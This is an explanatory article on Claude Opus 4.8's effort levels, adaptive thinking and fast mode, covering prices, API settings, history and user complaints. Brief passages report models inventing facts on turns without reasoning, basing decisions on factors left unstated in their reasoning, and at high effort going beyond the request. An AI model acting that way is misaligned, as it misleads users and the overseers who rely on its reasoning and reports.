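# Effort levels, adaptive thinking and fast mode in Claude Opus 4.8

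## The three controls and what changed with Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model, on 28 May 2026. It is available through the claude.ai chat application; Cowork, a tool for office work with files and documents; Claude Code, a programming tool; and the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. Three controls govern how the model runs. The effort level sets how much the model writes and does for a response. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide, on each request, when to reason and for how long. Fast mode generates text faster at a higher price.

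### Tokens, price and waiting time

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages roughly four characters, based on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which equate 100,000 characters with about 25,000 tokens. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, so the same page can have different token counts in two models with different tokenizers.

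Anthropic charges one price per token for input (everything the model reads, including earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents) and another for output (everything it writes). At standard speed, Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Much of the gap comes from how these models run, though the exact ratio of five to one is a commercial choice. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the hardware can process many input tokens at once. It has to generate output one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The same machine can therefore process far more input than output in an hour.

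Longer answers also take longer because the model writes one token at a time. The time to first token is the initial wait while the model reads the prompt and starts up. After that, the writing time is the number of output tokens divided by the output tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to write and a 5,000-token one takes 100 seconds.

Anthropic bills thinking tokens, which the model writes as reasoning before or between the parts of its answer, as output. On Opus 4.8 the API leaves their text out of the response unless the developer asks for a summary, but the charge is the same either way. A 500-token answer that follows 4,500 thinking tokens costs 12.5 cents in output and takes a hundred seconds, compared with 1.25 cents and ten seconds for the answer alone. An estimate based on the length of the visible text can therefore be off by a factor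 of ten. On 27 May 2026, the day before the launch, Anthropic added a field to each API response that gives the number of thinking tokens within the billed output.

Effort and adaptive thinking both change how many tokens the model writes, while fast mode changes only how quickly it writes them. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, this mode runs the same model in a different serving configuration that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, with little or no improvement in the time to first token. In the example above, the hundred seconds of writing would drop to forty at best. Users can combine the controls because they act on different quantities, and Anthropic suggests fast mode with a lower effort level when a task is simple and speed matters most.

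### The announcement of 28 May 2026

Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as "a modest but tangible improvement on its predecessor", Opus 4.7, and covered the controls at some length in the announcement. A new effort selector appeared beside the model menu in claude.ai and Cowork, on all plans. According to Anthropic, the model thinks more often and more deeply at higher settings, while at lower settings it answers sooner and uses up a subscriber's usage limit more slowly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, counted the selector among the "smaller additions" in the release. Developers had already been able to set effort through the API for six months, so the main change was that people using claude.ai and Cowork could now set it too.

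Opus 4.8 defaulted to high effort in every product. Anthropic called this the best overall balance of quality and user experience but gave no figure to support that judgement. For difficult tasks and long unattended jobs, it recommended the next level up, labelled "extra" in the claude.ai menu and `xhigh` in Claude Code. Max was the level above that.

In Claude Code, the default effort level went from xhigh on Opus 4.7 to high on Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 at high uses about as many tokens as Opus 4.7 did at its default, with better performance. The announcement does not specify whether that default was the one in Claude Code or the one on the API. If it was the one in Claude Code, then high on Opus 4.8 uses about as many tokens on these tasks as xhigh did on Opus 4.7, and the same level name can mean different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic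 also raised the rate limits in Claude Code to accommodate the extra tokens that higher levels use, but did not state by how much.

The standard price did not change with Opus 4.8. Anthropic had charged the same $5 and $25 for each new Opus model since *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, its November 2025 announcement. The same page can still cost more than it did on older models, because Opus 4.7 introduced a tokenizer that turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the kind of text. Anthropic's notes on later models still use Opus 4.7 as the dividing line, so a comparison of bills between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 or earlier should allow for the difference.

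Fast mode for Opus 4.8 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard rate and a third of what Anthropic had charged for it on earlier models. Developers could use it in Claude Code if they had enabled extra usage (paid use beyond their plan's limits). On the API it was a limited research preview, and according to Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist*, customers had to ask their account manager for access or join a queue.

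Anthropic gave two conflicting accounts of how fast mode started in Claude Code. In its notes for API developers, it wrote that subscribers on Max, one of its paid plans, "now default to fast mode" on Opus 4.8. *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026), Anthropic's bulletin for Claude Code users, said that Opus 4.8 had become the default model on Max and several other plans, and that fast mode now used Opus 4.8 by default once a user switched it on with `/fast`. The bulletin is more likely to be right, because fast mode required extra usage and an automatic switch would have charged subscribers for speed they had not asked for.

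Adaptive thinking was the least visible of the three controls at launch because it was already the only thinking mode on Opus 4.7. It was off by default on the API. As the software company Appwrite noted, the model does no thinking unless the request sets `thinking: {type: "adaptive"}`, so a developer who changed the effort level without adding this line would have got a response without any thinking tokens. Anthropic also changed how the model behaves in this mode. It says Opus 4.8 starts to reason only on turns that need it and wastes fewer thinking tokens than Opus 4.7 at the same effort level.

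### How the controls arrived

None of the three controls was new in May 2026. They had come in over the preceding six months, mostly on the API first.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Effort setting on the API, in beta |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Adaptive thinking; effort out of beta, with the levels low, medium, high and max |
| 7 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Fast mode, as a research preview |
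| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | The level xhigh, between high and max |
| 12 May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Fast mode extended to this model |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Effort selector in claude.ai and Cowork; cheaper fast mode |

Anthropic introduced the effort setting with Opus 4.5 because developers sometimes want the model to keep working at a problem and sometimes want a quick reply. Until Opus 4.6, Anthropic said in announcing that model, developers could only turn extended thinking on or off. Those who turned it on also set a manual thinking budget, a maximum number of thinking tokens, in a field named `budget_tokens`. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model judge when deeper reasoning would help, with the effort level making it more or less selective. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.6 could overthink simple tasks, adding expense and delay, and advised users who noticed this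 to lower the effort level from high to medium. It later added the xhigh level to fill the gap at the upper end, tuning it for programming and other multi-step jobs that run for more than half an hour and may consume millions of tokens.

Anthropic removed the manual thinking budget in Opus 4.7, though some guides, such as Weeks's *Which Claude model should you use?*, date the removal to the release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, states in its documentation that Opus 4.7 supports only adaptive thinking and rejects any request that contains a manual budget with a 400 error (invalid request). Opus 4.6 still accepted the setting, though Anthropic had already marked it for removal. Opus 4.8 kept the rule from Opus 4.7, so an application that ran on Opus 4.7 will not break on Opus 4.8 for this reason, but one that moves straight from Opus 4.6 will fail on its first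 request with a budget.

In claude.ai, effort and thinking are separate settings that users can combine freely, and the thinking switch is in the effort menu, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page current in late 2026. The switch is missing for models on which thinking is always on. Anthropic names six models on which app users cannot turn thinking off. The oldest is Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, so the restriction cannot have begun with Opus 4.8. No exact date is available, because Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps contain no entry about the switch between November 2025 and November 2026.

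Under the general rule on Anthropic's help page, Opus 4.8 users should still have the switch. This is uncertain because the page's list of models with an effort selector includes Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 but omits Opus 4.8, the model that introduced the selector. The omission may be a mistake. On the API, Opus 4.8 accepts requests with thinking turned off at any effort level.

### Opus 4.8 in late 2026

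Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.8 twice. Opus 5 followed eight weeks later at the same standard price, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reported that it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, at a lower cost per task. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026 and is cheaper than both. Anthropic's *Models overview* advises most users to start with Opus 5.5 and recommends the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 for the most demanding work.

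| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $25 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| Fast-mode price, input / output | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| Default effort level | high | high | medium |
| Thinking on the API | off unless the request turns it on | on by default; a request can turn it off at high or below | always on |

Opus 4.8 is still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active, and Google Cloud says it will retire the model no earlier than 28 May 2027. Some people also get answers from Opus 4.8 without choosing it. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it set claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork to send requests flagged by the new model's safety filters to Opus 4.8 by default.

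Anthropic deprecated fast mode for Opus 4.8 on 30 October 2026 and set its removal for 30 November, after which the API was to return an error for any fast-mode request to the model. Anthropic directed fast-mode customers to Opus 5.5.

Some requests written for Opus 4.8 run differently or fail on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that a request with no effort level runs at medium on the new model, so a developer who relied on the default and changes only the model's name drops from high to medium without an error message. A request that explicitly turns thinking off, which Opus 4.8 accepted, fails on Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises deleting that setting and choosing a lower effort level.

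## How the effort setting changes the model's work

The model receives the effort level as an instruction along with the user's request. Developers set it in the API field `output_config.effort`. Omitting the field is the same as setting it to high, the default on Opus 4.8. The setting works because Anthropic trained the model to do more or less for a task depending on the level it receives. Changing the level does not load a different model or cap the length of the output.

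### From the request to the finished task

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how Claude Code handles a request. Claude Code first combines the user's message, standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files already in use and a description of the available tools into one package for the model. A tool is a function outside the model that can, for example, read a file or run a command. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short block of text with the tool's name and arguments, which Claude Code then carries out.

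According to Anthropic's developer reference page *Effort*, the effort level shapes the rendered prompt, which is the full text that the API assembles for the model to read. Changing the level between requests can therefore invalidate a prompt cache (the stored processing of an unchanged beginning of a prompt). On some later models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a developer can also use a system message (an instruction from the developer's software, not the user) to change the level partway through a conversation.

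The server then splits the prompt into tokens and runs them through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Each run produces a probability for every token that could come next. A request doesn't change the weights, but the text of the prompt changes these probabilities. If the prompt contains a source file, the model becomes more likely to write code that fits that file. If it contains a low effort level, the model becomes more likely to write a short answer with few tool calls, because it learned to do so in training. Hallie doesn't explain how Anthropic does this training, except to say that the team watches for overthinking, which makes the model less effective.

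On every turn, the effort level sets how thorough and how certain the model has to be before it treats the task as done. At higher levels the model often starts by writing a plan, and the level influences how broad and detailed it is. Hallie gives the example of a debugging plan with three possible causes. If the first check finds the bug, the model can drop the other two and finish early. At a higher level it is more likely to check them anyway or test the fix again.

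Raising the effort level leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not add knowledge. If a programming library came out after training, the weights contain no information about it, whether effort is set to low or max. The effort level does affect how likely the model is to open the library's documentation, if it has a tool for that. Switching to another model replaces the weights. Hallie compares Opus at low effort to five minutes with an expert, who still has all their experience but reads the code quickly.

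### Why effort is not a token budget

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model adjusts how much work it does to suit the problem, and the effort level raises or lowers that amount without setting a token limit. Even at low effort, the model will think when a problem is hard enough, but less than it would at a higher level.

Two requests at the same effort level can therefore differ widely in cost. A question about a capital city should cost little even at xhigh, since the model generally does not pad simple tasks to match a high setting, while a difficult bug can become expensive even at medium. A developer who needs a guaranteed limit on cost has to set it separately.

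`max_tokens` is the hard limit on the output of one request, including thinking. When the output reaches it, the API cuts the response off, possibly mid-sentence. The limit applies even at max effort, which Anthropic describes as having no constraints on token spending. For Opus 4.8 at xhigh or max, Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens, to leave room for thinking and tool calls, and adjusting from there.

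A task budget gives the model an advisory number of tokens for a whole job, and the model tries to wrap up as it nears that number. Asking for brevity in the prompt works similarly. Hallie considers both more helpful than `max_tokens` for most purposes, because the model can finish its work in an orderly way.

### The five levels

Anthropic describes how particular effort levels affect thinking and what they are used for. For tool calls and explanations, it describes only how lower levels differ from higher ones, so the middle columns below show where each level falls in the range from low to high. The thinking column applies to Opus 4.8 with adaptive thinking turned on. A subagent is a second instance of a model that takes on part of a larger job.

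| Level | Thinking | Tool calls | Explanations and checks | Use that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | Brief; the model may skip it on simple problems | Few and terse, with several operations combined in one call | No introduction, a short confirmation at the end, few checks | Short, well-defined tasks, such as classification, quick lookups and work for subagents |
| medium | Less than at high; the model may skip it on simple problems | Fewer than at high | Shorter explanations and fewer checks than at high | Average workflows that need good results at lower cost |
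| high | Almost always, and in depth | As many as the task needs | Often a plan before acting and a detailed summary afterwards | Complex reasoning, nuanced analysis and difficult programming |
| xhigh | Almost always, with more room than at high | Repeated calls and long searches | More checking than at high | Programming and other multi-step jobs of over 30 minutes; detailed web search |
| max | Almost always, with the most room | As many as might help, whatever the cost | The most checking, with some risk of overthinking | Problems at the limit of what the model can do |

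When the model reads a file, the contents become part of its input, so a tool call of 50 tokens can add thousands of input tokens to each later step. At a lower effort level, the model makes fewer tool calls, so it generates fewer tokens and accumulates less input.

These savings come with less thorough work. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, is more likely at low effort to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early when following long instructions. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it recommends adding an explicit checklist to low-effort requests that have several parts, which restores some of the lost thoroughness.

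At the upper effort levels, more work can make an answer worse. In a lesson for users of claude.ai and Cowork, Anthropic lists the signs of too much effort: longer responses that are no better, work that goes beyond the request, and correct answers that the model abandons after further checking. On most tasks, the max setting on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 adds considerable cost for a fairly small gain. The risk of overthinking is greatest on tasks that need little reasoning or a fixed output format, because extra work can't improve them much.

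### Effort when thinking is off

Effort affects all the tokens the model writes, including its thinking, the text for the user, and the tool calls with their arguments, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic's help page for claude.ai gives a narrower and less accurate description of effort, as how much thinking Claude applies to a response.

The model writes its reasoning, tool calls and text one token at a time with the same weights, and the effort level in the prompt influences every token. There is no separate thinking component that the level could speed up or slow down. If the developer turns thinking off, the model writes no reasoning, but the level still affects its tool calls and text.

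The effort level changes how Opus 4.8 works even when thinking is off, which is the default on the API. Suppose a developer lowers the effort from high to low, with thinking off, in a tool that answers questions about a company's files. The model will tend to open fewer files and combine several searches into one call. It will also skip introductory remarks and confirm the result in a line or two. Raising the effort from low to high has the opposite effect and can also produce more comments in code.

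### One request at low and at xhigh

This invented example follows Anthropic's descriptions. A developer using Opus 4.8 in Claude Code writes, "The test for invoice totals is failing. Please fix it." The function that adds up an invoice rounds each line before applying the tax, but the test expects it to round once at the end. The function that produces refunds relies on the same code.

| | Low | xhigh |
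|---|---|---|
| Files read | The test and the function it calls | The test, the function, the code that uses it, the refund code and the company's notes on rounding |
| Tests run | The failing test, once, after the change | The failing test before and after the change, then the full set of tests |
| Questions to the user | Asks which rounding rule is correct if the code does not make it clear | Looks for the rule in the notes and asks only if it finds nothing |
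| Final summary | One sentence with the change and the test result | The cause, each changed file, the tests run and the effect on refunds |

At low effort, the developer gets a fix quickly but may discover the problem with refunds later. At xhigh, the model is more likely to find and fix that problem in the same run, but the developer waits longer, pays for more tokens and has more changes to review, including some they did not ask for.

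At lower effort levels, the model asks for missing context, as the row on questions shows, and Anthropic also describes it as going straight to action. Both behaviours save tokens. When the request contains enough information, the model acts on it at once. When something is missing, asking the user takes a few dozen tokens, while searching the project could take thousands. Hallie says that at lower effort the model would sooner ask for context than work it out using more tokens.

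Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes the same pattern in tests of two later models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. At higher levels, the models tried more edge cases (unusual inputs on which code often breaks), checked more of their work and made more choices on their own. At lower levels, they returned a starting point sooner, which suits a developer who wants to review each step and decide on the next. Anthropic did not report these tests for Opus 4.8, but it describes the levels in the same general way for both generations.

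Hallie shows one prompt at two effort levels, where the higher one produces roughly seven times as many tokens and ends with a more confident answer. At that ratio, a fix that takes 2,000 output tokens on Opus 4.8 would take 14,000, and its output cost would rise from 5 cents to 35. A single example can't establish a general multiplier. The difference might be almost zero for an easy task and larger for a long job with many tool calls.

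### Differences between models

Anthropic trains models to respond to the effort levels and calibrates the scale separately for each model. For example, Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Anthropic therefore advises developers to retest the levels when they move to a newer model.

Hallie also repeats Anthropic's launch comparison of token use at the default settings of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. That guide is for Claude Code users, so the comparison probably refers to Claude Code's defaults. If so, high on Opus 4.8 uses about as many tokens as xhigh did on Opus 4.7.

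Opus 4.7 also follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. At these levels, it keeps to what the user asked for, while Opus 4.6 might do more. An application that ran well on Opus 4.6 at low can therefore return less thorough answers after an upgrade with the same settings. Anthropic's *Effort*, in the version from the launch of Opus 4.8, recommends that developers who see shallow reasoning on complex problems raise the level before trying to fix the problem through the prompt. Developers who have to stay at low to keep waiting times short can add a sentence telling the model that the task needs careful, multi-step reasoning. Anthropic extends this advice to Opus 4.8.

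Lower effort should shorten explanations on Opus 4.8, since that is the general rule and Anthropic lists no exception for this model. On Opus 5, lowering effort reduces thinking but does not reliably shorten the visible reply, and on Fable 5.2 reply length barely changes. Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt instead. Reply length can be a misleading guide to the effort setting on these newer models, because a short reply may follow a great deal of hidden thinking.

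If a user selects xhigh on Opus 4.6, which does not have that level, Claude Code runs the request at high, the next supported level down.

The differences also affect users whose requests Claude Code passes to Opus 4.8 because a newer model's safety filter flagged the requests. Since 1 October 2026, the user's effort level has stayed the same after such a switch. Before then, it changed to Opus 4.8's default, high. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default, medium, therefore now stays at medium on Opus 4.8. Users can check their effort level with `/effort status`.

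### Ultracode

When Opus 4.8 came out, the effort menu in Claude Code included an "ultracode" entry beside the ordinary levels. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, published the same day, explains that ultracode set the effort level to xhigh and let the model decide when to use a workflow. The API has only five effort levels, so ultracode was not a sixth level above max, although it looked like one in the menu.

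A workflow is a script that the model writes to divide a large job among many subagents. Claude Code runs the script in the background, and the subagents read files, make changes or check one another's findings. The model normally starts a workflow only if the user asks for one, but with ultracode on, it can start one for any substantial task without being asked. A single request can lead to several workflows in a row, such as one to understand the code, another to change it and a third to verify the result.

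Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* shows developers how to build a similar mode from ordinary parts of the API, and states that there is no hidden level above the published ones. The example has three components:

- an ordinary effort level, in this case xhigh;
- a system message which tells the model that the mode is on, with a short reminder every ten user turns and a notice when the mode ends;
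- a description of the workflow tool which tells the model to use it without asking first while the mode is on.

In this example, the model can queue up to 200 subtasks in one call, with ten subagents running at a time. A second group of subagents then tries to refute the first group's results. Each subagent works at the same effort level as the main model.

Most of the extra work in ultracode therefore comes from the number of agents. At launch, each agent worked at xhigh, one level below max. By default, Claude Code allows up to 16 agents at once and 1,000 in a single run, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. According to the same page, ultracode turns off the warning that normally appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens. Anthropic treats turning on ultracode as agreement to large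 runs, so a user who expects a slightly stronger version of max can reach a usage limit much sooner than planned.

Until 28 September 2026, ultracode meant xhigh plus permission. Anthropic then made it a separate switch that works at any effort level, such as medium. Starting Claude Code with `--effort ultracode` still sets the level to xhigh as well as turning ultracode on. The switch is still available only on models that support xhigh, including Opus 4.8.

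Claude Code also recognises the similar word "ultrathink" as a request for deeper reasoning on one turn. In recent versions, typing it in the terminal can raise that turn to xhigh, but it does not give the model permission to launch workflows.

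## Adaptive thinking instead of a fixed thinking budget

Developers using Opus 4.8 can turn thinking on or off but cannot set a token budget for it, which they could still do on Opus 4.6. The model now decides how much to think, and many users of Opus 4.7 complained that it often decided wrongly.

### How the manual budget worked

With a manual budget, the model could reason for up to roughly the number of tokens in `budget_tokens` before it started its answer. Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens. The budget normally has to be smaller than `max_tokens`, because the thinking and the answer share that limit. Anthropic suggests starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. Above 32,000, it recommends batch processing, in which the developer submits requests and collects the results later, because a live connection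 may time out before the model finishes.

Anthropic calls the fixed thinking budget "a target rather than a strict cap", and the model could stop well before reaching it. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the model might use 2,000 on one problem and nearly all 10,000 on the next. Only `max_tokens` was an absolute limit. However, the budget ensured that the model thought on every request, including those that needed no thought.

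Manual budgets also worked poorly with tools on Opus 4.6. In manual mode, that model could think before its first tool call but not between calls, so it could not reason about a file it had just opened before making the next call. Opus 4.5 could think between calls if the developer added a special header to the request. Adaptive thinking allows this without any extra setting.

### The old request and the new one

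This table shows the same request with a manual budget on Opus 4.6 and with adaptive thinking on Opus 4.8.

| Field | Opus 4.6, manual budget | Opus 4.8, adaptive thinking |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `"claude-opus-4-6"` | `"claude-opus-4-8"` |
| `max_tokens` | `16000` | `16000` |
| `thinking` | `{"type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 10000}` | `{"type": "adaptive"}` |
| `output_config` | left out | `{"effort": "high"}` |

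The last line is optional because high is the default, but it shows where the developer now controls the depth of thinking. Anthropic gives no formula for converting a budget into an effort level, so a developer who chose 10,000 tokens after careful testing has to test again.

Opus 4.8 returns a 400 error if the old `thinking` line stays in place. Deleting the whole line clears the error, but thinking is off by default, so the model no longer reasons before it answers. This problem is harder to notice because the application still works.

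A `max_tokens` limit that suits plain answers is often too small once thinking is turned on and the model reasons about hard requests. The API then gives `max_tokens` as the reason the response stopped. The developer can raise the limit if those requests needed the reasoning, or lower the effort level if they did not. Software that treats the first part of every response as the answer will also fail whenever the model thinks, because the response then starts with a thinking block, a separate section that contains the reasoning.

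### How the model decides whether to think

With adaptive thinking on, the model judges how complex each request is and whether reasoning would improve the answer. Within the same conversation, a simple factual question may get an immediate reply, while a proof or a difficult bug usually leads to a long stretch of thinking.

Sean Strong, the product manager for claude.ai, explained in April 2026 that Anthropic trains the model itself to decide from the context when to think. He contrasted this with a router, a separate program that sends each question to a suitable model or setting.

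The model decides again after each tool call whether to think. In the earlier example of the failing invoice test, it might think at length about the cause, open the refund code and think again, then skip thinking when the final test run passes. A recent version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes this as the usual pattern, in which most of the reasoning comes right after the user's message and steps that only process a tool's result can go without it. The model also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

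In two cases, Opus 4.8 stops thinking without the API returning an error. If a developer forces the model to use a tool, the response begins with the tool call and contains no thinking. If the developer switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API turns thinking off for that request. Anthropic therefore advises changing the thinking setting only after the model has finished its whole response to the user.

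### What a developer can still steer

Anthropic recommends choosing an effort level first and adding prompt instructions only if the model still thinks too much or too little. An instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing text at the start of a conversation, affects every turn. For example, the developer could write that thinking adds delay and is worthwhile only for problems with several steps.

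An instruction in a single message affects only that turn. Anthropic's examples are "Please think hard before responding" and "Answer directly without deliberating". A program that runs a long job could add the first to planning steps and the second to routine confirmations.

Prompt instructions are less reliable than the effort level. The Opus 4.8 version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort "a calibrated control rather than a wording-sensitive instruction" and warns that asking for less thinking may lower quality on tasks that need it. If one phrase has no effect, Anthropic suggests trying a more direct one. On Haiku 5.5, the phrase that discourages thinking does not work reliably. Anthropic advises developers to run a sample of real requests with and without the instruction and compare how often the model thinks, how many tokens it writes, how long it takes and how good the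 answers are.

Wording does have an advantage in long conversations, because adding a sentence to the newest message leaves the prompt cache usable, while changing the effort level does not. In a demonstration on Opus 5.5, Anthropic asked three questions about the opening of a novel. The second request reused all 3,546 stored tokens. When Anthropic lowered the effort from medium to low for the third, the API had to process and store those tokens again. Opus 4.8 lacks the later option to change effort for a single message, so adding a sentence to the prompt is the cheaper way to get more thought on one turn.

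### What the user sees of the reasoning

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API never returns the model's raw reasoning, only a summary that a different model writes. On Opus 4.8 the developer has to ask for the summary, while Opus 4.6 returned it by default. An application that displays the summary will therefore stop showing it after an upgrade from Opus 4.6 until the developer adds `display: "summarized"` to the thinking setting. Leaving the summary out lets the answer start sooner.

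The model can continue from its earlier reasoning after a tool call, even when that reasoning is hidden. Each thinking block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software sends the block back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts the reasoning for the model.

The thinking blocks also show whether the model thought. A block with empty text means the model thought but the API omitted the text. If there is no block, the model skipped thinking.

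Anthropic says summaries keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse. In an earlier post about making reasoning visible, Anthropic warned that attackers could study a model's thoughts to find ways around its safeguards. It also reported that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their thinking. A summary can help a user notice that the model has misread a request, but it is weak evidence of why the model gave a particular answer.

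In claude.ai, the reasoning appears in a section that users can expand. Claude Code began hiding it in February 2026. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that most people did not look at it and that skipping the summaries reduced waiting time. He said the change affected only the display and users could restore the summaries with the setting `showThinkingSummaries: true`. Several people replied that they did read the reasoning, to stop the model when it headed in the wrong direction or to spot an instruction they had forgotten to give. Hiding the reasoning also made it harder for users to tell whether the model had thought at all, at a time when they were beginning to suspect that it often had not.

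### The dispute over user control

Anthropic's main argument for adaptive thinking is that a fixed switch wastes time on easy questions. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, a guide for app users, says that when people left thinking on with Opus 4.6, every question "paid the thinking tax whether it needed to or not". With adaptive thinking, they can leave the switch on and get quick answers to simple questions and careful answers to hard ones. Cherny also wrote, without giving figures, that adaptive thinking "tends to work better than fixed thinking budgets across the board".

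Complaints began with Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that users were angry about Claude's performance, and Cherny pointed to the introduction of adaptive thinking and a lower default effort level in Claude Code, which Anthropic later reversed. He also examined five transcripts that one user had sent him. Every request had run at high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. Writing as bcherny, he reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number for the payment service Stripe and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested a setting that forced a fixed budget.

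This is the most direct evidence for the critics, since it comes from Anthropic and compares turns within the same sessions, but it covers only five transcripts from one user. One person in the discussion said the suggested remedy made a huge difference, but another soon reported similar errors with the setting on and concluded that adaptive thinking was not the cause. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not accept a fixed budget, so their users cannot try this remedy.

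After the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the complaints shifted to work other than programming. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a blog survey of early reactions, quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's complaint that the model "regularly decides that non-math/code stuff is 'low effort'". Mollick wrote that it rarely seemed to think about analysis, writing or research, and that its answers on such tasks were often worse than those he had got from Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Turning adaptive thinking off meant no thinking at all, and he could set effort levels in Claude Code but not in Cowork. He cautioned that he had not tested everything and that his findings were not definitive.

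Strong's remark about routers was a reply to this post. He accepted that the feature was "not tuned perfectly" in claude.ai, said that his team was working on it and asked for examples of questions on which the model should have thought. His correction helps explain how the system works, but it does not answer the complaint, because a careless answer is equally unhelpful to the user whether a router or the model made the mistake.

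Others described similar problems. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, wanted the model to think as much as possible every time, and not to improvise halfway through a complex conversation about immigration status. Mikhail Parakhin, a technology executive, found Opus 4.7 much better than its predecessor at coding but said he had to fight adaptive thinking on other tasks. Some users reported that the model thought more after the first few days, and thezvi also believed Anthropic had adjusted it.

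Part of what Mollick noticed may have had another cause. He linked the model's lack of thinking to its not searching the web. Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.7 states that this model uses search and connected services less often than Opus 4.6 and is more likely to answer from what it already has. A quick reply without sources could therefore have resulted from less thinking, less searching, or both.

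On a version of MRCR, a test of finding specific passages in very long conversations, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. thezvi's understanding is that the older model relied on a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. If that is right, losing manual budgets lowered the score on this task. Less thinking does not always mean worse answers, however. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the tester Håvard Ihle found that Opus 4.7 with no thinking roughly matched Opus 4.6 at high effort, using a tenth of the tokens. Neither result isolates the effect of adaptive thinking, because the two models differ in other ways.

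Some weeks later, in *Is Opus 4.7 a Downgrade?*, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach made a different argument, focused on programming. He accepts that Opus 4.7 may be the better model on average but objects that users can no longer force it to reason deeply. Opus 4.6 let them set a thinking budget, whereas in his view even max effort in Opus 4.7 is only a request. When a database migration goes wrong, a developer needs to know whether the cause was the model, the prompt or too little reasoning, and a fixed budget let them hold the amount of reasoning constant.

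Schmalbach also points to Anthropic's incentives. Thinking uses computing capacity, which the company was short of in early 2026, and adaptive thinking gives it more influence over how much the model thinks. He acknowledges that this does not prove Anthropic has secretly reduced thinking, and he cites its September 2025 statement that it does not lower quality because of demand. He argues that users cannot rule out a reduction for themselves, but they partly can, because the API reports the number of thinking tokens for each response. A developer who logs that number would notice a general decline, although not its cause.

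He overstates what users lost when he calls the old control deterministic. A budget was a target, and Opus 4.6 could stop early if a problem seemed easy, so two runs with the same budget could use very different amounts of thinking. Users did lose the assurance that the model would think at least a little before every answer. That matters most in cases like the one Cherny examined, where the errors came on turns with no reasoning.

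### Research on models that choose how long to reason

A model can learn when to skip reasoning, at least in mathematics. *AdaptThink*, a May 2025 paper by Zhang, Lin, Hou and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, to teach a small open model to choose between thinking and answering directly. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, normally reasons at length before every answer. The reward favoured direct answers as long as overall accuracy did not fall. The model practised both kinds of response from the start, because it would otherwise hardly ever have tried answering directly. On three sets of mathematics problems, its responses became 53% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points.

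Fang, Ma and Wang took a similar approach in *Thinkless*, published the same month. Their model begins each response with one of two special tokens, which commits it to either a short answer or a long chain of reasoning. It first learned both styles by imitating two other models, and was then trained by reinforcement learning to choose between them. The researchers had to score the choice separately from the answer, because a single token would otherwise count for little beside the thousands that follow. On several mathematics benchmarks, the model used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often.

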